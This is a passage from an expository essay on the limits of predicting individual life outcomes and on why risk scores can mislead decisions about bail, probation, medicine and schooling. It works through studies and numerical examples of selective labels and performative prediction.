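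The ceiling depends on what share of births result from failed contraception. If the share is 1%, the ceiling for the survey is 0.94. If every unplanned birth in the Netherlands counts as a failure, the share is 17% and the ceiling is 0.86. The survey holdout has only 395 people, so the 95% interval for the best model's score is wide, from 0.68 to 0.83. Under the second assumption, the best model might therefore already be fairly close to the ceiling. The gap is much wider for the registers, where the best model scores 0.59 and the ceiling is at least 0.88.

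The true limit is probably lower than the simulated one. Real couples change their minds, put off trying or separate, and chance also affects jobs, health and whom people meet. But genes and health records might predict some of what the simulation treats as luck.

### Large group differences and poor individual forecasts

Recorded features can be important even when they predict individual outcomes poorly. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, Breen and Seltzer (2026) linked the 1940 census answers of 121,000 American men born in 1910 to their death records. They tried to predict each man's age at death from his education, income, race, occupation, marital status and housing at about age 30. All the men died between 1975 and 2005, in their mid-sixties or older.

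Men with college degrees lived nearly three years longer on average than men with only elementary schooling. Yet the best model, which combined several algorithms, had an R² of 0.013, and most of its predictions fell between ages 76 and 82. In a shorter account, *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?*, Breen and Seltzer compare the three-year gap between the groups with a spread of more than 25 years within each.

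A simplified example shows how both results can hold. Suppose two groups of equal size live to 77 and 80 on average, with a standard deviation of eight years within each group. Each group's average is 1.5 years from the overall average, so group membership accounts for a variance of 1.5² = 2.25. The variance within groups is 8² = 64, so R² is 2.25 / 66.25, or about 0.03. If lifespans follow a bell curve, a random member of the longer-lived group outlives a random member of the other only about 60% of the time. The real R² is lower, partly because most men in the cohort had neither the most nor the least schooling.

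Suppose further that schooling caused the whole gap, which the census data cannot show. Extending that schooling to 100,000 men in the shorter-lived group would then add about 300,000 years of life, a very large effect, even though schooling barely helps predict when a particular man will die. A known cause may therefore predict little, and a low R² is no reason to conclude that a cause is weak or that inequality is small. This supports the view that the Challenge tested something different from what many of those 750 articles were meant to establish.

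A strong predictor is not always a cause; a barometer, for example, predicts storms without causing them. Stated intentions to have children predict births well, probably because they reflect a person's relationship, finances and wishes, but persuading people to give a different survey answer would not lead them to have children.

Studies of mortality can also look more successful when they include people of many ages. *The limits of predicting individual-level longevity* (Badolato, Decter-Frain and colleagues, 2026) applied 12 models and more than 150 features to a large survey of older Americans. The models ranked people by risk fairly well but left most of the variation in lifespan unexplained. According to Breen and Seltzer, age was by far the strongest predictor. They avoided this effect by studying men born in a single year. In both studies, predictions were less accurate for Black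 Americans and for people with little education.

### Why the forecasts are poor

Small samples explain some of the failures. The Fragile Families data have six features for every training family, so a much larger study might well have produced better forecasts. But sample size cannot be the main problem in predicting births, where accuracy levelled off long before all the data were used. It is also an unlikely explanation for lifespans, where the data covered 121,000 men and only a modest number of features.

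Missing features better explain the errors in predictions from the Dutch registers, given how much the question about intentions improved predictions from the survey. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model also raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people for whom both were available. The organisers had left out medical records because they are so sensitive. Yet the interviews suggest that the useful facts are often peculiar to one family, like Lola's neighbour. Lundberg and colleagues point out that recording more such facts would reduce irreducible error, but each new feature also adds to what the model has to learn. Without data on many more people, the increase in learning error could cancel out the reduction in irreducible error.

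Long horizons make outcomes harder to predict because they leave time for events such as a death, a new school or a move to the basement. It is less clear how quickly accuracy declines as the horizon grows. Cantrell and colleagues, whose own study used a fixed horizon of six years, call for research on this question.

The births simulation gives the clearest evidence for chance because it rests on medical knowledge rather than on a model's failure. The evidence for other outcomes is less direct. *Luck and Predictability in the Life Course* (Sage, van de Rijt and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that name unexpected events as a likely cause of unpredictability, along with thousands of estimates of how random events affect people's later lives.

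These causes affect some outcomes more than others. In the 484-outcome study, the best-predicted outcomes included whether the carer was still married to the child's other parent (R² of 0.63), the child's height, weight and skin colour, and household income (0.53). Most of these change slowly, so an earlier measurement predicts them well. Outcomes that concerned only the parents had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for those that concerned only the child. Scales that combine several answers were more predictable than single questions, presumably because random errors in the answers partly cancel out.

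Adults are often easier to predict in other datasets too. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study of people in their forties that reached an R² of 0.53 for hourly wages, although it predicted total income and employment poorly. They also cite accurate forecasts of which students will drop out of school. General statements about "life outcomes" therefore cover cases that differ greatly in predictability.

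### Models trained on life histories

The standard methods in these studies represent a life as one row in a table. Some newer ones process it as a sequence of events, much as a language model processes a sentence. The best known is life2vec, a transformer (the type of neural network used in language models) that a Danish team trained on registry data covering six million people. One of its tasks was to predict which adults between 30 and 60 would die within four years. It was right about 78% of the time, better than the simple models the team compared it with. It scored 0.41 on a corrected version of the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

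The event-sequence model in the Dutch contest, a version of life2vec, did slightly worse than boosted trees even with millions of detailed histories to learn from. The language model also did slightly worse than boosted trees. Both entries date from 2024, so they do not show how well current language models could predict outcomes from the same registers.

A more recent system has done better on a different task. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter language model on the written-out histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey. They cut each history at a random point and had the model predict the next recorded event. It predicted the right type of event in 61.6% of cases, compared with 58.2% for boosted trees, and both the right event and the right age in 35.3%, compared with 15.0%. When the next event was the person's death, the model predicted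 it 29.8% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the trees.

The improvement in timing is large, but predicting the next event is easier in some respects than predicting a teenager's grades six years ahead. The next event may be only months away, and some events follow others almost automatically, as the end of military service follows its start. Liu and colleagues did not test their system on the Fragile Families outcomes or the Dutch births.

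Another new approach is the tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN. Its developers train it in advance on many different prediction problems so that it can handle a new table with little tuning. This could help with small surveys. Cantrell and colleagues did not test it on their 484 outcomes and regard its performance on them as an open question.

### Why "inherently unpredictable" does not follow

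Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to inferring from poor forecasts that lives are unpredictable. They divide prediction error into four parts. Three are epistemic, meaning that they come from a lack of knowledge: the features are incomplete or badly measured, the outcome is badly measured, or the model has not learned the true relation between them. The fourth, which they call aleatoric error, is pure chance. As long as any epistemic error remains, nobody can tell from the total error how much is due to chance.

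How predictable an outcome is depends on the information used to predict it and on how researchers define the outcome. Predicting whether someone will ever have a child is a different problem from predicting when, and a person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than their vote two elections later.

Yan and Rahal use "irreducible" more strictly than Lundberg and colleagues do. Lundberg and colleagues count the effect of the neighbour who got Lola ready for school as part of the irreducible error because the task did not include that fact, but Yan and Rahal would call it epistemic because an interviewer could have asked about it.

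Their argument seems correct to me, and it applies as much to all 160 entries in the Challenge together as to any one of them. But it also makes optimism about prediction very hard to refute, because however many models fail, someone can always reply that they would have succeeded with a better feature. Yan and Rahal themselves accept that chance may play a large part and that some data may be impossible to collect.

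A convincing case for a limit on prediction requires knowledge of how the outcome arises, as in the case of births. Couples who are alike in every recorded respect conceive in different months, and some pregnancies fail because of random errors in cell division. Sivak and colleagues accept that better biology might one day explain part of this variation. Predicting it would require measurements from inside the body in every monthly cycle, and they expect that these will probably never be available for a whole population. These studies include no comparable simulation for evictions, layoffs or school grades, so it is unknown how much forecasts of those outcomes could still improve.

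## Predicting who is at risk and knowing whom an action would help

Some decisions require only a forecast. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares a person who sees clouds and must decide whether to carry an umbrella with a policymaker in a drought who must decide whether to pay for a rain dance. The chance of rain is all the first person needs to know, but the policymaker needs to know whether dancing causes rain, which even a perfect weather forecast would not show.

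Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome and π(X₀, Y) the payoff. Kleinberg and colleagues split the value of a small change in the action into two terms:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the action's direct value, given the outcome. An umbrella is useful if it rains and a nuisance if it doesn't, so deciding whether to take one requires a forecast of Y. In the second term, ∂Y/∂X₀ is the causal effect of the action on the outcome. This effect is zero for an umbrella because taking one doesn't change the weather. For a rain dance, the first term is zero because dancing has no value unless it brings rain.

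Their real example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who soon dies of something else. They trained a model on 65,395 operations, using 3,305 features from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on another 32,695. Overall, 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the 1% whom the model ranked as riskiest, about 44% died in that period. In a simulation, they reassigned the operations of the riskiest 10% to eligible patients at lower risk. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived.

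Kleinberg and colleagues took two precautions to keep this a prediction problem. They left out deaths in the first month, which the surgery itself might have caused. They also considered whether the riskiest patients might gain most from a new joint. Visits for joint pain, physiotherapy and injections did not vary significantly with predicted risk, which suggests that the need for surgery didn't either. So even in this favourable case, deciding who should have surgery requires both the forecast and some knowledge of what the operation does for those who survive.

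In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) estimate the social return on algorithmic tools in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. They find large benefits at no net cost to the government in each case, which they see as a reason for more research and careful evaluation, but not necessarily for wider use of these particular tools.

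### Bail, lending and social support

A decision is a pure prediction problem if the action does not change the predicted outcome and the action's payoff, given that outcome, is known. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also treats prediction as enough when the action changes the outcome but the decision-maker already knows exactly how.

Bail belongs to this wider class if the judge can only release or detain the defendant and cares only about new arrests before trial. Detention changes the outcome by a known amount, because it reduces the chance of a new arrest in the community to zero. The number of arrests it prevents therefore equals the number that release would have led to, and ranking defendants by risk is the same as ranking them by the effect of detention.

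This stops being true once the judge has other options, such as cash bail, supervision or a text-message reminder before the hearing. Some defendants pay the bail and go free, and nobody knows in advance how much a reminder will help. It also stops being true if the judge cares about what happens after the trial. If people lose their jobs because of a month in jail and some of them later steal as a result, detention has an effect that no forecast of behaviour on release can measure.

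A lender who refuses a loan cannot lose money on it, so to decide whether to make a loan on fixed terms, the lender mainly needs to estimate the chance of default. But lenders also set interest rates and repayment schedules. A higher rate means larger instalments, which may cause some defaults, so a lender who wants to choose the best rate needs to know how many defaults each rate would cause.

Social support fails the test because its purpose is to change the outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues nevertheless list choosing high-risk young people for special programmes as a prediction problem. That example seems closer to the rain dance. It is a prediction problem only if the programme helps the people at highest risk most, and a forecast of risk cannot establish this.

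### Two outcomes for each person

Researchers usually describe an action's effect on one person by comparing two potential outcomes. Y(0) is what would happen without the action and Y(1) is what would happen with it, where 1 means a rearrest and 0 means none. The effect is Y(1) − Y(0), so −1 means that the action prevents a rearrest. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. A judge, for example, cannot both release a man and set bail for him on the same charge. Researchers therefore estimate averages. E[Y(1) − Y(0)] is the average for everyone, which is the average causal effect in another notation, and E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x] is the average for people with features x.

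*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) divides defendants into four types by their two potential outcomes, one under the action, cash bail, and one under the alternative, release without it.

| Type | Outcome if released without bail, Y(0) | Outcome with cash bail, Y(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No rearrest | No rearrest |
| Preventable | Rearrest | No rearrest |
| Backlash | No rearrest | Rearrest |
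| Hopeless | Rearrest | Rearrest |

The harsh label "hopeless" refers only to these two decisions. Some other kind of help might still work for the same person.

A risk score estimates the chance of rearrest without the action. In terms of the four types,

risk = share preventable + share hopeless

net reduction in rearrests = share preventable − share backlash

Two groups of equal size might each have a 60% risk of a bad outcome without an action. The action might prevent the outcome for 5% of people in the first group and 40% in the second, while the remaining 55% and 20% at risk would have it either way. If the action didn't cause the outcome for anyone else, it would do eight times as much good in the second group, but a perfectly calibrated risk score would be 60% for both.

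A randomised trial can measure the net reduction in rearrests, but not how many people an intervention helps and how many it harms. Suppose that support lowers the rearrest rate from 60% to 55%. It may have prevented rearrest for 5% of the group and harmed nobody. But the same figures would result if it prevented rearrest for 45% of the group and caused it for 40%.

Imai and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the value of each decision to be a sum of separate parts, one for what happens and one for what would have happened under each alternative. Setting bail for a safe defendant can then count as worse than setting it for a preventable one, although neither is rearrested. Under this restriction, researchers can estimate the average value of a decision rule without knowing how many people belong to each type, as long as the data include every confounder. Decisions based on a risk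 score are the special case in which bail has the same value for preventable and hopeless defendants. Imai and colleagues apply the framework to a trial in Utah, but they do not build a score for courts to use.

### A hundred places on a programme

Suppose that a probation office has 100 places on a support programme and two groups of 100 people who could take part.

| | High-risk group | Moderate-risk group |
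|---|---|---|
| Rearrested without support | 60% | 30% |
| Rearrested with support | 55% | 10% |
| Rearrests prevented by giving the group all 100 places | 5 | 20 |

Without the programme, police would rearrest 90 of the 200 people. That number falls to 85 if the office gives the places to the people at highest risk, and to 70 if it gives them to the people whom the programme helps most. Choosing by risk prevents fewer rearrests even though the risk model is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of about 0.65.

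But a much better forecast would help. If support never causes a rearrest, the 25 people whose rearrest it would prevent (5 in one group and 20 in the other) are all among the 90 who would be rearrested without it. An office that could identify those 90 exactly could give each of them a place and prevent all 25 rearrests, although the other 65 people would still be rearrested. The contests and studies of individual lives give little reason to expect forecasts that good. Doubling the number of places would prevent the same 25 rearrests without any forecast. Raji and colleagues similarly argue that agencies should consider expanding a programme or improving what it offers, as well as choosing who takes part.

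An office might also deliberately choose the high-risk group because it thinks people in the worst position have the strongest claim to help. Many American homelessness services rank people with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which assesses vulnerability, meaning the chance of becoming homeless again without extra support. Raji and colleagues accept that protecting the worst-off is a serious reason for such a ranking, but they object to agencies adopting this priority only because the tool they acquired predicts risk. In the example, giving priority to the high-risk group results in 15 additional rearrests.

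### Low risk because of treatment

The risk scores discussed so far estimate the chance of a bad outcome without the action they are supposed to guide. Many scores do not, because that action was taken for some people in the training data.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case, a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One program learned simple rules from the data, including the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Using the rule to send them home would have denied them the treatment that lowered their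 risk.

The hospital needed to know the risk under home treatment, but for patients with asthma the records showed the risk under intensive care. A holdout test could not reveal the problem, because the patients with asthma in the holdout data had also received intensive care.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still judged them too risky to use on patients. It could have corrected the asthma problem, but it could not tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but a researcher could see the weight on asthma and change it.

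Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of model to data on 14,199 of these patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features, so doctors can inspect and edit each part. It slightly outperformed the other methods they compared, with an AUC of 0.857, and the asthma pattern appeared again. The model also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to a lower risk of death, and they suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains these links too. Being able to read the model made the errors easier to spot, but it did not show the correct risk. If hardly any patients with asthma stayed at home, the corrected weight has to come from medical knowledge or other data.

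### Prediction under interventions

In *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (2025), van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues argue that mistakes of this kind are still common in medicine. They examine three usual ways of handling earlier treatment and find that none reliably gives the risk estimate a doctor needs.

Some modellers include treatment as a feature. A model from New Zealand gives a 75-year-old smoker who takes blood pressure medication a 15% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. If a doctor changes only the entry for medication to "no", the predicted risk falls to 11%. The lower figure is not a reason to stop the medication, because the model leaves out earlier high blood pressure, which is probably a confounder.

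Some risk models are built only on data from patients who had the treatment, or only on data from those who did not. EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, was built entirely on data from patients whom surgeons had already chosen to operate on. Its predictions may therefore be wrong for patients whose surgeons are still deciding whether to operate.

Modellers can also ignore treatment, as in the pneumonia project. British doctors use a model called QRISK3 to help decide who should take statins, which lower cholesterol. Its developers did not account for some patients starting statins during follow-up. A person may therefore get a low risk score because similar people later took the drug.

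Van Geloven and colleagues recommend "prediction under interventions", or estimating a person's risk under each option being considered. A doctor would see, for example, a ten-year risk of 12% without statins and 9% with them. The two figures are more useful than the difference alone, because treatment may be unnecessary if the untreated risk is very low, however well it works, and a painful treatment may not be worthwhile if the treated risk is very high. Developers should also state whom the model is for, when doctors should use it, and which treatments its predictions assume. Van Geloven and colleagues urge the bodies that issue reporting guidelines for medical prediction models to add such requirements.

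These estimates require either a randomised trial or adjustment for every confounder. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, stress that nobody can test whether the adjustment is complete. The finished model is also hard to check, because the records show each patient's outcome under only one option.

### Knowing the outcome but not the remedy

Agencies often have several kinds of help to choose from, and even a perfect forecast can be a poor guide to choosing among them. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a college that wants more first-year students to return for a second year. Financial aid would help students who leave because a job takes up their time, while those who leave because they never learned enough calculus need a tutor.

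Suppose the college has 1,600 students, and students return only if they have enough time and know enough calculus. A quarter lack time and a quarter lack calculus, independently of each other. Then 900 students will return, 300 lack only time, 300 lack only calculus and 100 lack both. The college can take one action per student.

| What the college knows | Students it tutors | Extra students who return |
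|---|---|---|
| Exactly who will leave | 700 | 300 |
| Who lacks calculus | 400 | 300 |
| Who lacks calculus but has time | 300 | 300 |

The forecast in the last row is the worst of the three, missing 400 of the 700 students who will leave. Yet with it the college gets the same result using the fewest tutors. If help is cheap enough, the college can also offer financial aid to some of the students it does not tutor, and here too, knowing why students would leave is more useful than knowing which ones will.

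Liu, Barocas and colleagues prove a general version for outcomes that are either good or bad. If one action would fix every bad outcome, no other single piece of information is more useful than the outcome itself. Otherwise, some other piece of information is always more useful, as long as the benefit of a good outcome outweighs the burden of acting.

The theorem assumes that the college understands how each problem leads to the outcome and can measure anything. In practice, grades may already be on file, while finding out who is overworked might take 1,600 interviews. Using a risk score to decide whom to interview could then be a sensible first step. Liu, Barocas and colleagues suggest predicting several specific problems, each with a known remedy, as a programme at Georgia State University has done.

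### Testing decisions as well as predictions

Accurate predictions do not guarantee better outcomes, so the outcomes themselves have to be measured. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) collects mixed results from tools in use. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State, an advising programme guided by data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. The trial tested the data and the advising together, so it does not show how much the predictions contributed. An observational study of Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropout suggested that the system had little or no effect.

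A widely used hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of cases when outside researchers tested it, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. This failure to predict accurately in a new setting does not show that an accurate alarm would have been useless.

Raji and colleagues propose tracing a score's effects through the category it puts a person in, the decision someone then makes, and the outcome. A score affects outcomes only if it changes a decision, so evaluators should ask separately whether the tool changes decisions and whether the changed decisions help. Ideally, they would randomly assign which cases or staff receive the score. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) likewise recommend judging medical models primarily by how they change treatment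 and patients' health.

The distinction between changing decisions and improving outcomes also matters for tools that estimate effects. In one large pilot study that Liu, Raji and colleagues mention, randomly chosen caseworkers saw which employment programme would probably help each jobseeker most, but they largely ignored the advice.

### How far risk can stand in for effect

Defenders of risk scores reply that risk is easier to estimate in practice. An agency can estimate risk from the records it already has, but it usually needs an experiment to estimate effects reliably, and effects are harder to measure even then. Suppose the probation office runs a trial with 500 people from each of its two groups and gives support to half of each group. The estimated effect in the high-risk group would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, larger than the true effect of five points.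 If the office used 500 people only to estimate that group's risk, the margin would be about four points.

But to allocate its places, the office only needs to know which group gains more. Because the true effects differ by 15 points, the same trial would rank the groups correctly more than 99 times in 100. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (Casacuberta and Hardt, 2026) develops this idea for M groups. Estimating every group's effect to within an error of ε requires a number of participants proportional to M/ε². For natural distributions of effects, the paper's method achieves the same total benefit with a number proportional to M/ε. At an error of five percentage points, the factor multiplying M falls from 400 to 20. On data from real trials, the method found nearly optimal allocations with surprisingly few participants.

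Effects may also be small, as the Wisconsin study suggests. If support lowered rearrest by one percentage point in one group and two in the other, choosing the second group would prevent two rearrests per 100 people instead of one. A trial would need far more people to show which group benefits more, and the office would gain little from it. A more important question would be whether to spend the money on something else.

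People at high risk often do gain the most from treatment. A treatment that halves everyone's risk lowers an 80% risk by 40 percentage points and a 20% risk by 10. Philipona, Mainetti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials* that the benefit depends on baseline risk in many clinical situations. But if a treatment halves the odds rather than the risk, the risk falls by about 5 points for someone at 10%, 17 points at 50% and 8 points at 90%, so people in the middle gain most.

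Philipona and colleagues used simulated medical trials to compare two ways of estimating a treatment's effect on individual patients. One first predicts each patient's risk and then estimates how the effect varies with it. The other lets the effect vary separately with each patient characteristic. The simpler, risk-based method was more accurate in most scenarios, though its advantage shrank as the trials grew. This is good evidence that risk can be a useful summary of a patient, but it does not justify treating whoever has the highest risk, because the method still needs a randomised trial to estimate whether the benefit rises or falls with risk.

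Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, examined five real trials of grants for very poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk gained more on average, but gains varied widely among people with the same risk. When Sharma and Wilder could estimate effects accurately, choosing people by estimated effect did substantially better than choosing them by risk. This held even when the estimates were somewhat biased, and for a policymaker who gave extra weight to helping the worst-off.

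To get such accurate estimates, however, they had to let the model see part of the outcomes in advance, which no agency can do. With only the available features, most of the trials did not support accurate estimates of who would gain more. The results therefore show how much agencies could gain from better data, and why an agency without such data might reasonably choose whom to help by risk.

Seyedsalehi and colleagues argue that in psychiatry, if a trial has shown that a treatment works on average, it makes sense to offer it to the people at highest risk. They reject the claim that models which ignore causes "may be futile at best and actively harmful at worse". Their example is OxMIV, a tool that estimates the risk of violent offending within a year among people with severe mental illness. A high score can prompt a further assessment, more frequent appointments or help with housing.

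This is a reasonable policy if extra help is unlikely to do harm and nobody knows who gains most. But an average effect can hide large differences between groups. In the probation example, a trial that reported only one figure for both groups would show that support lowers rearrest by 12.5 percentage points. An office relying on that figure would expect to prevent 12 or 13 rearrests by giving its 100 places to the high-risk group, but it would prevent only five.

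## When decisions based on a score change the data that test it

Agencies seldom run trials before they rely on a score. They usually check it against their own records, which earlier decisions have shaped. If a judge detains a man before trial, nobody learns whether police would have rearrested him. If a probation officer watches a woman closely because of her score, the officer may notice offences that would otherwise go unrecorded, and the supervision may also change how she behaves. The law, the job market and police practice also change for reasons unrelated to any score. Outcomes that are missing, altered by a score or changed by outside events can all make a test misleading, but they need different remedies.

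### Outcomes that nobody observes

Selective labels are outcomes that appear in the data only for people who received a certain decision. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named the problem in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) defines the recorded outcome as Y = D × Y*, where D is 1 if the judge releases the defendant and 0 if the judge detains them, and Y* is what would happen if the defendant were released. A recorded zero can therefore mean that the defendant stayed out of trouble after release or was in jail.

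Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files, and a judge releases only the 600 who come to the hearing with a relative. Police rearrest 120 of the 600, or 20%. A model trained on these files gives everyone a risk of 20%, and a holdout test on other people whom the judge released confirms the figure. But suppose police would have rearrested 180 of the 400 people in jail if the judge had released them. A court that trusted the model and released everyone would then see 300 rearrests instead of the expected 200.

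If the judge had used only facts on file, a modeller could estimate the missing outcomes of detained people from those of released people with matching records. Even then, standard corrections often fail, as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. One reason is that judges may have released nobody with a certain kind of record, which leaves no one to compare. To fill some of the gaps, they suggest using cases on which experts consistently agree. That works if the experts agree because they recognise the risk, but not if they all make the same mistake.

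If a model would detain someone whom the judge released, we can check the record to see whether the model was right, but if it would release someone whom the judge detained, there is no outcome to check. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same problem as a graduate student advising a microlending company. A parole office that scores only people already out of prison avoids the problem, because it can test the score on the same kind of people, as long as the rules for release stay the same.

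### What lenient judges reveal

Judges differ in how many people they release, and some courts assign defendants to judges more or less at random. Suppose a second judge hears 1,000 similar cases and releases 800 people, and police rearrest 200 of them.

| | Released | Rearrested | Rate among those released | Possible rate if everyone were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 600 | 120 | 20% | 12% to 52% |
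| Lenient judge | 800 | 200 | 25% | 20% to 40% |
| Straight line through both | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 30% |

The ranges in the last column run from the rate if none of the detained people would be rearrested to the rate if all of them would. The lenient judge's range is narrower because fewer outcomes are missing. To get a single figure, a researcher has to assume something about the people whom even the lenient judge detains. Assuming a straight line gives 30%, which happens to be right in this invented case.

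Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, applied this idea to New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. Judges released 72% of defendants, and 30% of those released missed a court date or were rearrested. The method would ideally use a "supremely lenient" judge who released nearly everyone. No judge did, but some released 85% or more, so the researchers projected from the most lenient judges to full release. A model fitted with this correction had a mean squared error about 12.5% lower than a model fitted only to released defendants. That gain is an estimate that relies on the same projection, because nobody observed how the detained defendants would have behaved if released.

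Researchers who do not want to project the missing outcomes can report a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only partial answers when judges may have seen information missing from the data, and exact answers under stronger assumptions. According to D'Amour, the width of the range depends on how many people the model would accept whom humans rejected. If a model would release only 50 of the strict judge's 400 detainees, the number of rearrests among the people it releases is uncertain by at most 50.

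A randomised trial comparing judges who see a score with judges who don't avoids much of this difficulty. Ben-Michael and colleagues show, as D'Amour explains, that such a trial identifies the difference in the two groups' errors exactly, even though outcomes are missing in both. Random assignment gives each group about the same number of defendants whom police would rearrest on release. If the judges with the score release 20 fewer of these people, they must have detained 20 more of them. The same trial gives only a range for a model deciding alone.

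### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A performative prediction changes the outcome once someone acts on it, whereas selective labels only hide what would have happened on release. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this effect made economic forecasting impossible, because people would respond to any forecast that had enough authority. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the subject by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), recounts the 1954 reply by Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon that at least one forecast will come true after publication if the outcome responds to the forecast without jumps.

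Suppose that people stay at home when they expect hospitals to fill up, so a published forecast of p leads to actual occupancy of 0.9 − 0.5p. A forecast of 90% is self-defeating because occupancy reaches only 45%, while a forecast of 60% comes true. *Performative paternalism* discusses this problem in the Covid-19 pandemic, when forecasts could prompt measures that made them wrong. A school that identifies likely dropouts and helps them also hopes to prove its forecast wrong. Predictions can also be self-fulfilling, as when a lender predicts a high risk of default and charges a higher interest rate, which then causes the default.

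Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning. They write θ for a model's adjustable numbers and D(θ) for the distribution of features and outcomes that follows when people use that model. An ordinary holdout test treats the distribution as fixed. If the model changes it, there are two different senses in which a model can be best:

- θ is performatively stable if no other model would predict the data in D(θ) better.
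- θ is performatively optimal if its error on D(θ) is no larger than any other model θ′ would have on its own data, D(θ′).

An agency can check whether a model is stable by collecting data while using it and seeing whether retraining would change it. Checking whether the model is optimal would require knowing what data every other model would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces give no reason to doubt it.

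Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. To add numbers to their example, suppose the chance of heads is 60% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 60% raises the chance to 62%. Retraining then gives a forecast of 62%, which raises the chance to 62.4%, and with further retraining the forecast settles at 62.5%. That forecast is stable because it matches the rate it produces, and its expected squared error is 0.2344. A forecast of about 66.7% produces a rate of only 63.3%, so it doesn't match the resulting data, yet its expected squared error is slightly lower, at 0.2333. The error is lower because the higher forecast moves the coin further from an even chance, where outcomes are hardest to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as distinct from learning.

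Retraining converged here because the coin responded only weakly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, γ how sharply the error rises away from its minimum, and β how strongly a change in the data shifts the slope of the error. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of methods that learn continuously also converges, no matter how the data respond, though convergence does not guarantee a good result.

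### Accurate on its own data, and worse for people

Steering can be harmful because the error in these definitions measures only the quality of the forecast. Suppose a school scores 100 similar pupils and moves them to a class without final exams if their predicted chance of dropping out is above 50%. The dropout rate is 90% among pupils who are moved and 20% among those who stay.

| Forecast for each pupil | Pupils who drop out | Average squared error |
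|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 20 | 0.16 |

Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated on the data they produce, and both are stable. The first is also performatively optimal, since an outcome that happens to nearly everyone is easier to predict, but it leads to 70 more dropouts than the second. A school that started with the first forecast could retrain its model every year without finding anything wrong.

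Decisions based on a score can also make it look accurate without changing the behaviour it predicts. Suppose a probation office labels 1,000 people high-risk and another 1,000 low-risk, although 30% of each group will commit one offence. Officers supervise the high-risk group closely and detect 80% of its offences, compared with 40% in the other group.

| Label | Offend | Share of offences detected | Recorded offenders |
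|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 300 (30%) | 80% | 240 (24%) |
| Low-risk | 300 (30%) | 40% | 120 (12%) |

The records show twice as many offenders in the high-risk group. The label has an AUC of 0.60 for recorded offences but 0.50 for actual offences. A model retrained on these records would assign the same labels. If the office had swapped the labels at the start, the records would have supported the swapped labels just as well. In the earlier example of patrolled areas, police had concentrated on one area before anyone built a model, whereas here officers use the score to decide where to look.

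The office could uncover the error by supervising a random sample from each group equally closely, which would show the same rate of offending in both. The ordinary records alone would not be enough, because supervision may also deter people from offending. If close supervision halved offending in the high-risk group to 15%, officers would detect 120 offenders there too. The label would then look useless, even though acting on it had prevented 150 offences.

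### Prophecies in medicine and sentencing

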